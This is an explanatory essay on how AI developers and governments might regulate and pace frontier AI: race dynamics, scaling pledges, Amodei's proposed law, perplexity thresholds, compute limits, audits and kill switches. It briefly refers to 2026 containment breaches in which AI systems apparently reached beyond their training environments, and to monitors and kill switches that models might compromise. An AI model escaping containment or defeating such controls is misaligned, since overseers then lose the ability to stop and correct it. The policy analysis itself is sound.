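Suppose two developers, A and B, are equally advanced, and each has to decide whether to wait until its containment is ready. To use invented numbers, a developer gains 10 points by getting ahead and loses 10 by falling behind. For each developer that doesn't wait, A and B each lose an average of 6 points because of the added risk of a serious accident, which could lead to public distrust and emergency laws, for instance.

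| | B waits | B doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −16, B: 4 |
| A doesn't wait | A: 4, B: −16 | A: −12, B: −12 |

Whatever B does, A is 4 points better off if it doesn't wait. The same is true of B, so neither waits and both end up on −12, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

A rule that applies to both developers can remove the temptation, but only if somebody notices when one of them breaks it. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors notice and *F* the fine. Waiting then pays if

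$$dF > 4$$

A fine of 5 points is enough if inspectors notice nine violations in ten, but it has to be more than 40 if they notice only one in ten.

The dilemma is milder in practice, because an accident usually harms the developer that caused it more than it harms a rival. Wiblin mentions in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attacks on Hugging Face. If a developer expected to lose more than 10 points from its own accidents, it would wait even without a rule.

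Companies still worry about falling behind. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

### Pledges with exceptions

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

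OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also has an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

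There is a reasonable argument for such exceptions, since a careful developer that stops alone may leave the frontier to a careless one. But Anthropic's exception applies when the race is closest. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so a policy like this wouldn't oblige either to pause. OpenAI's exception is narrower because it applies only if a rival has released something, so a rival's badly contained training run would not be enough.

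Written policies don't fully predict what companies do, though. Both companies paused work in 2026, and Anthropic moved its next pretraining run to January without a public promise from its rivals to do the same. Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's June pledge, to slow down only if every rival did too, as one the company would never have to keep.

### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 30 November. It sets out five principles for a law that would cover companies with models at or near the frontier, but not smaller companies.

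The first principle requires a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model, starts using one internally, or releases one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents.

Under the second, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable, provided they followed a clear procedure. This power matters more for containment than anything else in the essay, because most of the breaches of 2026 happened during training or testing, when a regulator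 that could act only on releases could not have intervened.

The third principle would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. The fifth would let the authorities block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values for them.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and build their successors without human involvement. A developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. The responsible agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, although *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports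 that it could grow over time.

Such a wait costs less than its length suggests, because the old model can continue to help. If capability research runs at speed *v*(old) with the old model and would run at *v*(new) with the new one, a wait of *W* days sets it back by

$$W\left(1 - \frac{v_{\text{old}}}{v_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

| Effect of the new model on research speed | Loss from 14 days | Loss from 60 days | Loss from 90 days |
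|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule therefore slows development little when progress is steady and much more when a new model would cause a sudden acceleration. A speed limit should work that way, but the wait may still be too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He imagines six more generations of models once self-improvement has taken off. Six waits of 14 days would delay the last generation by at most 84 days, and six waits of 90 days would delay it by at most 18 months or so.

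Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, quotes a similar objection to the longer wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, says that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. That is probably too strong, since the fifth principle would let an agency block a model altogether. But without values for the thresholds, nobody can tell when the agency would block one.

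A waiting period also doesn't contain a model, because it restricts what people use the model for rather than what the model can reach. Under the exemption, a new model might spend its first weeks working on the security software meant to contain it. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic at least intends to use a model for this work only after confirming it is safe to use internally.

### OpenAI's thresholds

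Altman and Brockman published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and those limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

To measure capability, they would rely partly on *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text it has not trained on and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over *n* tokens

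$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

and perplexity is *e* raised to this power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures measured on OpenAI's internal code. The last column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

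| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki suggests that developers commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would stay below it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He thinks that AI could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that progress in alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

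He concedes four weaknesses. The first is that developers use different training data and test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. They also divide text into tokens differently, which affects log-perplexity because it is the total log loss divided by the number of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 100, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but not the differences in training data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

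Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki values it because new abilities tend to appear as it falls, but he acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so a threshold of 0.70 would be a guess about where danger begins.

Perplexity also misses advances made outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed that progress, and it would be a poor basis for deciding whether an RL run may start.

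Part of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's code were 0.60, a drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same drop would remove about a sixth. Equal drops in log-perplexity may therefore represent very different gains in ability.

Perplexity could still be useful as an alarm, alongside tests of what a finished model can do. Developers can often predict it from smaller models before they start a large pretraining run, so it could give early warning. But it doesn't measure the barriers around the model. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on *monitorability*, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. A developer could pass that threshold even with an open connection in its package store. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control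 Question* (2026), Altman likewise expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the near future, and doesn't mention containment.

The two proposals differ most over who sets the rules. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI wants standards that developers agree among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement without inspectors or fines doesn't reduce either developer's temptation to defect.

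### Tests of barriers and tests of paperwork

A rule tests containment rather than paperwork if it requires someone to attack the barrier and prevents the run from starting if the attack succeeds. OpenAI had a safety case for its run of 20 September, so it would have satisfied a rule that required only a document. Someone who tried to reach the internet from inside the training environment might have found the problem.

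The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. An auditor can confirm that all three are in place without attacking the barriers to test them. The accord has no legal force, so a developer could continue a run even after a damning audit. Altman says the companies agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices, and he hopes perplexity will help with that, but a shared measure of capability would not test the barriers.

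A code of conduct such as Microsoft's can commit a company to testing its barriers, but it is not itself a test. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up could be more useful, because it could specify one test for every developer, including how strong the attacker has to be. It would have to publish the test and let outsiders run it, because otherwise its members would be assessing their own barriers.

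Illinois's audit law has the advantage of imposing a legal duty, which doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own written policy, a company with an undemanding policy can pass even if its barriers don't fully contain its AI systems. An audit that included an attack on a copy of the training environment would test containment.

California's plans deal more directly with engineering. According to Wiblin, the state government has recommended emergency powers to shut a model down, continuing oversight by independent evaluators, and kill switches that a company's own AI systems can't compromise. Engineers can attack a kill switch and measure how well it resists, although it serves to stop a model more than to contain it. None of this is law yet, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December. Wiblin argues that companies would struggle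 to avoid such rules by leaving California, because they can't move all their researchers out within months.

### What outsiders can count

The computing used in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run. Outsiders can estimate it from chip sales, visits to data centres and electricity use, without seeing the model. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement on superintelligence that makes use of this. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

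These two limits support each other. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so the largest unmonitored cluster would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

or about five years, to reach the banned amount. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on a limited number of larger sites.

Outsiders need access to a developer's systems to check containment, because they can't judge it by counting chips. A sealed data centre and one with an open internet connection may have the same chips and use the same electricity.

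| Rule | What an outsider needs to check it | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Records of chips, site visits, electricity use | More efficient training methods |
| Limit on perplexity | The model, and a text it has not trained on | Gains from RL and reasoning |
| Waiting period | Records of every job the new model works on | Capability work labelled as safety work |
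| Containment condition | Live network settings, all alerts, and permission to attack a copy | Flaws that the attacker couldn't find |

It may be hard to check whether a developer has kept to the waiting period. For example, a tool that finds mistakes in a model's training makes the model both safer and more capable, so even an evaluator with full access would have to judge whether using it broke the waiting period.

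A different problem with a compute limit is that it weakens as methods improve. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a fixed limit would permit a model that today needs eight times the limit. According to thezvi, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity said on X that, for this reason, perplexity is "directionally much better" than compute alone. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to compute limits.

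California's recommendations combine the two kinds of check. They would let the state limit how much computing power a company devotes to AI systems that do AI research. Outsiders can see a company's total computing power but not the share used for this research, so enforcing the limit would require the same internal access as enforcing a containment rule.

Inspectors enforcing a containment rule can still use compute to decide where to look. A regulator could require every developer to register runs above a certain size, find unregistered ones by counting chips, and send a team to attack the barriers at each registered site. The registration threshold would have to be lower for reinforcement learning (RL) runs than for pretraining, since a small RL run on a capable model can be more dangerous than a large pretraining run with no tools.

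### Whether a common rule is needed, and whether it would work

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can act responsibly without a rule, but it is weak evidence that other companies will, or that Meta will with its next model. Outsiders also can't tell whether Meta's standard for going ahead matches anyone else's. Zuckerberg's objection is more convincing against a fixed delay than against a containment condition, which a developer with sound barriers could meet at once.

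Other critics doubt that regulators could apply such a condition. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. A case-by-case system might then give dangerous work "a stamp of approval", a phrase Common Dreams quotes. thezvi similarly worries that a company could write risk reports to satisfy the law while doing something else in practice. Anthropic already has a framework for California's law and a separate policy of its own.

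This criticism applies more to judgements about models than to tests of barriers. To find that a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet, an inspector doesn't have to predict what a model will be able to do. But the inspector does need some idea of the model's future abilities to decide how strong an attacker to test the barriers against, so the criticism still partly applies to containment rules.

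Rules can also favour incumbents. Large companies can spread the cost of security staff and audits over far more revenue than newcomers can, and they have more influence on how legislators write the rules. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies helps with the cost, although a newcomer would face all of it as soon as it approached the frontier. On influence, Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Promoting that draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay. He says he intends to make passing his principles one of his top priorities, so the company's position on the next strong bill will be better evidence of what it supports than the draft or the essay.

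Amodei's plan partly protects against weak regulators. A federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they had followed every rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, liability raises the cost of a developer's own accidents, even when inspectors miss the violation. It works poorly for a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

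### Rivals abroad and competition law

An American rule would not bind Chinese developers, who might catch up while American ones waited. Amodei rejects a pause for this reason. He would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. He also backs measures against unauthorised *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests.

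The size of the lead determines how much delay would erase it. If the lead were six months and each generation lost 15 days to a waiting period, the lead would last 12 generations if nothing else changed. Chinese developers who rely on distilling or stealing American models would also slow down, because those models would arrive later. Some containment work also makes theft harder, which helps preserve the lead. The objection is therefore fairly weak against a containment condition that delays development by days or weeks, and much stronger against an open-ended pause.

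An American rule may not be enough. A breach at a Chinese developer could damage computers anywhere, so safety would eventually depend on barriers that American inspectors can't access. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The request implies that these tools are not ready.

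Competition law may prevent developers from solving the problem among themselves. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three companies agreed to delay their next models by two months, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit supply, whatever their motive. According to The Indian Express, Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

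Under antitrust law, an agreement on a test is probably safer than an agreement on a date, because each company could still go ahead as soon as it passed. OpenAI's common limits seem riskier, since developers would promise one another not to build models beyond a certain level. A law avoids most of the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

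### Whether only a ban is enough

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is not enough. Their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Sanders compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where it is sensible to brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

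Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He cites the benefits of AI, his belief that developers can build it safely, and the risk that authoritarian states will build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out that it was wrong, and asks whether he would want a pause that included every relevant developer. These are fair questions, because the argument about authoritarian states doesn't apply to a pause that those states also observe.

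Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to stop and then resume in a worse position, and prefers a speed that governments can adjust. But he says no one yet knows what an adjustable speed would mean in practice. A full stop has a practical advantage, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is idle much more easily than they can confirm that its barriers hold.

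That advantage would be smaller under the bill's permanent ban, which requires someone to decide when a system surpasses human abilities. Developers would still need to contain the models they were allowed to keep. The breaches of 2026 came from models that a ban on superintelligence would probably not have covered.
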